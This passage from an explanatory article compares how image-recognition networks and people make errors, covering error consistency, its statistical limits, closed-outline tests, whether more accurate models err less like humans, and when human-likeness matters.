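| Network | Accuracy (%) | Plain agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.4 | 0.597 | 0.165 |
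| ResNet-50 | 55.9 | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 70.8 | 0.758 | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 82.9 | 0.764 | 0.169 |

Noisy Student had the highest plain agreement of all 52 networks, but its error consistency was about the same as that of AlexNet, a far weaker network from 2012.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person takes the silhouette of a bear for a dog and a network takes it for an oven, error consistency counts both answers as wrong. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore also measured how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. This test is stricter, but it can use only the pictures that both observers got wrong, and there are few of those when the pictures are easy.

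Xu and colleagues reanalysed the human answers from the 2021 study, which covered 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They ranked these conditions by difficulty, measured as the drop in people's accuracy from undistorted pictures. The pattern of people's mistakes depended much more on difficulty than on the kind of distortion, so it is risky to average over all strengths of blur, for example, and report the result as "likeness on blurred pictures". In 11 of the 65 conditions people did no better than chance, so there was hardly any human pattern for a network to match. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors at both moderate and strong distortion, though no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. The article's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether convolutional networks or vision transformers come closer at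 each level, so neither ranking is safe to cite.

### Networks that err like each other

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks on silhouettes, line drawings and the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. On the mixed pictures, the average error consistency was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Later networks were no more consistent with people than AlexNet, which scored 0.080. The networks' errors were closer to people's on silhouettes, where networks with better ImageNet scores also erred more like people.

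The team also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops that had led the Brain-Score ranking. Its designers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. CORnet-S had an error consistency of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were no more human despite its feedback loops and high ranking.

A model's error consistency with people should be compared with the figure for two people, not with 1. People lapse, guess and differ from each other, so even a perfect model of human vision would fall short of 1. High consistency doesn't prove that a model and a person use the same method, just as two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result.

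*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* suggests that such different networks failed alike because they had learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same data, but only 0.10 with a second ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. The results on silhouettes fit this explanation less well, with values of 0.71 and 0.67 for the same two comparisons. A vote among several networks trained on the same photographs may therefore correct fewer errors than one would hope.

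Some later networks make errors closer to those people make. CLIP had the best average in 2021, at 0.281, and on sketches a few networks trained on very large sets erred more like people than like standard networks. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a new best on the same 17 sets for Imagen, which was built to produce pictures from text and never trained to classify them, though a substantial gap remained between Imagen and people. On the six unfamiliar distortions of LAION-C, Li and colleagues found values up to about 0.4, which they regard as no improvement on older networks.

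### How far to trust the figures

Most of these studies published error consistency without confidence intervals. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) calculated them by repeatedly resampling the test pictures at random. With 400 pictures, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study.

That gap remained after the reanalysis because it averages over many pictures and people. The ranking of the networks was much less reliable, since each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals. In the Brain-Score ranking, a version of CLIP came first for error consistency with people, but any of the rest of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, never above 90%.

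They also explain error consistency by imagining a network that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and does the rest independently at the same accuracy. Error consistency then equals the share it copied. A1 and GoogLeNet had similar accuracies, so their error consistency of 0.30 is about what we would expect if GoogLeNet had copied A1's results on 30% of the photographs.

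This reading doesn't hold when accuracies differ, and a high figure may then be impossible. Suppose a person and a network would rank 100 pictures in exactly the same order of difficulty, and the person fails on the hardest 20.

| The network fails on | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The hardest 40 | 60 | 0.55 |
| The hardest 20 | 80 | 1.00 |
| The hardest 5 | 95 | 0.35 |
| The hardest 1 | 99 | 0.08 |
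| None | 100 | 0 |

The same pictures are hard for the network in every row. Its score rises until the network is as accurate as the person and then falls, only because the network makes fewer mistakes. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that the network had started to process images differently from people.

Klein and colleagues suggest choosing pictures that people get right half the time, because error consistency then always equals the share of copied answers. This makes the score easier to interpret, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high it can go. If people are right on 50% of pictures and the network on 95%, error consistency can't exceed 0.1, so it helps to print the highest possible value beside the measured one. A tester can also rank the pictures by the probability the network gave to the correct label, and compare that ranking with the percentage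 of people who got each picture right. This still works when the network makes few mistakes.

The limit doesn't fully explain Noisy Student's low value of 0.169, because the highest possible value given the average accuracies of the model and of people is about 0.7.

### Closed outlines and missing errors

Error consistency would have been useless in Funke and colleagues' closed-outline experiment. ResNet-50 was right 99.95% of the time, while people were right about 88% of the time. Because the network made so few errors, error consistency would have been close to 0 however the network solved the task, so the team had to change the drawings instead.

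The researchers had expected the network to fail at telling closed outlines from open ones, because people are thought to do this by joining the pieces of a line across the whole picture, and networks were believed to work mainly from local detail. Each drawing was 256 pixels wide and contained a main outline of three to nine straight pieces, either closed or open. Stray lines of one or two pieces, each at least 32 pixels long, surrounded the main outline. Both classes had a main outline so that the amount of line wouldn't reveal which class a drawing belonged to.

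Without further training, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 still did well when:

- the main outline had more edges than before, or was curved but not too large
- the stray lines were missing, or were asymmetrical
- one of the stray lines was itself a dashed closed figure.

The network's accuracy dropped moderately when the outline became much larger, and to about chance when the lines changed in width or colour. People did just as well with white lines as with black ones. The network's method depended on the line being black and people's didn't, so the two used at least partly different strategies to recognise a closed figure.

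This is weaker evidence that the network lacked the concept of a closed figure. To judge whether a line closes, a system first has to find the line. If the network's early layers had become tuned to thin black lines, it would fail on white ones even if its later layers could follow an outline. Its success with curves and extra edges is some reason to take that possibility seriously. A figure caption in the article states that the network did not learn the concept, but the main text includes the caveat that this is difficult to prove.

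The high score doesn't show that a network learned the concept either, since the patch-based network reached almost 90% by detecting loose ends on short edges. That clue worked only because the stray lines all had longer edges. When the stray lines were made asymmetrical, many had short edges too, and the patch-based network failed but ResNet-50 did not.

A tester could narrow this down by retraining only the earliest layers of ResNet-50 on white lines and freezing the rest. If accuracy recovered with few examples, the later layers could probably judge closure already. If it didn't, there would be stronger evidence that the network lacks this ability, though not conclusive evidence.

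### Are better networks becoming less like people?

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes and compared them with ten people from the 2018 texture study. The people averaged 71.9% accuracy, and the average error consistency between two people was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those also reached an error consistency of 0.489. The table shows all four and some of the others.

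| Observer | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5 | 0.319 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model errs like people. Across all 45 models, the more accurate ones erred slightly more like people, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among the 34 that were more accurate than people, the correlation in the published scores is close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were equally accurate, yet one erred noticeably more like people. The paper's title suggests that models err less like people as accuracy rises, but the data don't show this.

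Even that difference may be noise. The test used 80 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues advise, and scores for pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. People also saw each silhouette for only 200 milliseconds, so some of their errors came from the short display, a limit that didn't apply to the models. Still, it's striking that any model's errors resemble people's as closely as people's errors resemble each other's, even on one narrow task. Athreya and Malladi found that a model's rank on silhouettes did little to predict its rank on their other tasks, such as picking the odd colour out of three.

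The case for a real decline comes from different measures. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, looked at how well the units inside networks predict the activity of neurons in a monkey brain area involved in recognising objects. The fit improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then got worse as accuracy rose further. EVA-02, which outscored people on Shankar's corrected ImageNet labels, fitted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

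The team also ran an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, then compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. As network accuracy increased, the overlap again rose and then fell. The best match was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. More accurate networks relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks.

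This evidence doesn't depend on counting errors, so the arithmetic that lowers error consistency can't explain it, but it has its own weaknesses. A network can predict neurons' responses well for the wrong reasons, as happened when researchers planted patches of pixels in photographs. People's marks show what they believe they use, which may not be what they actually use. Geirhos and colleagues warn that some methods for showing what a network relies on have proved misleading.

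The 2021 results help explain how both sides can find support. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* found that accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly on the five of 17 sets where people were more accurate than the networks. On the other 12, where the best networks had overtaken people, higher accuracy did not come with more human-like errors. To catch up with people, a network has to stop failing on pictures that people find easy, which makes its errors more like theirs. Once it is ahead, it can gain only on pictures that people get wrong, and there is no reason for those gains to make its errors more human-like.

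Li and colleagues go further and write that better performance now indicates less human-like vision. The error figures they report match those of older networks, which supports the claim that networks aren't becoming more like people but doesn't show that they are becoming less so.

Results for vision-language models are also mixed. On six tests of reading charts, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that models' errors differed from people's by far more than variation among people could explain. But *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that only one of five kinds of error is still significant when current models describe a scene, which is that they sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do. In earlier models, failing to notice or recognise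 objects and inventing objects did more than this to make descriptions unlike people's.

Networks can also be trained to be more like people. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify ImageNet photographs while relying on the regions that people had marked. The networks then used more human-like regions, as intended. They also fitted the monkey neurons better and responded to adversarial changes more as people do, although the training didn't target either result. So the drift away from people comes at least partly from training that rewards only correct labels, and isn't built into this kind of model.

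### When likeness to people matters

A scientist modelling human vision needs a network that resembles people, so one that never errs where they do is a bad model, however high its score. This resemblance matters just as much when a network is used in place of human viewers. Athreya and Malladi mention programs that screen chart designs before anyone sees them. If people misread a chart's colours but the program doesn't, it will approve a chart that its readers can't use.

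People can also predict a network's failures more easily when its errors resemble their own. A supervisor who knows that a network struggles in fog, as people do, can step in when fog comes down. It's much harder to prepare for a network that handles fog well but fails when a line changes colour. Testing the network directly on such changes is better protection than an overall similarity score, though, because nobody can tell from an error consistency of 0.4 which images the network will get wrong.

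Different errors are an advantage when a person and a network work together. A1 and GoogLeNet were both wrong on only 2% of their photographs, so a team that always picked the better of their two answers would have been right on 98%. If their error consistency had been 1, they would have been wrong on the same photographs, and picking between their answers would not have helped. Real teams can't pick perfectly, and they gain only if somebody can tell which of the two is right.

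For sorting photographs or inspecting parts, accuracy is enough if the test images resemble the ones in use and the errors are about equally serious. Copying people's mistakes would make the network worse. Linsley and colleagues regret the drift away from biology, but they accept that unfamiliar strategies may be valuable for analysing medical images. A hospital should still look at which cases the network misses. Two networks that each miss 5% of tumours aren't equally safe if one misses small, slow-growing ones and the other misses large ones that any doctor would have caught.
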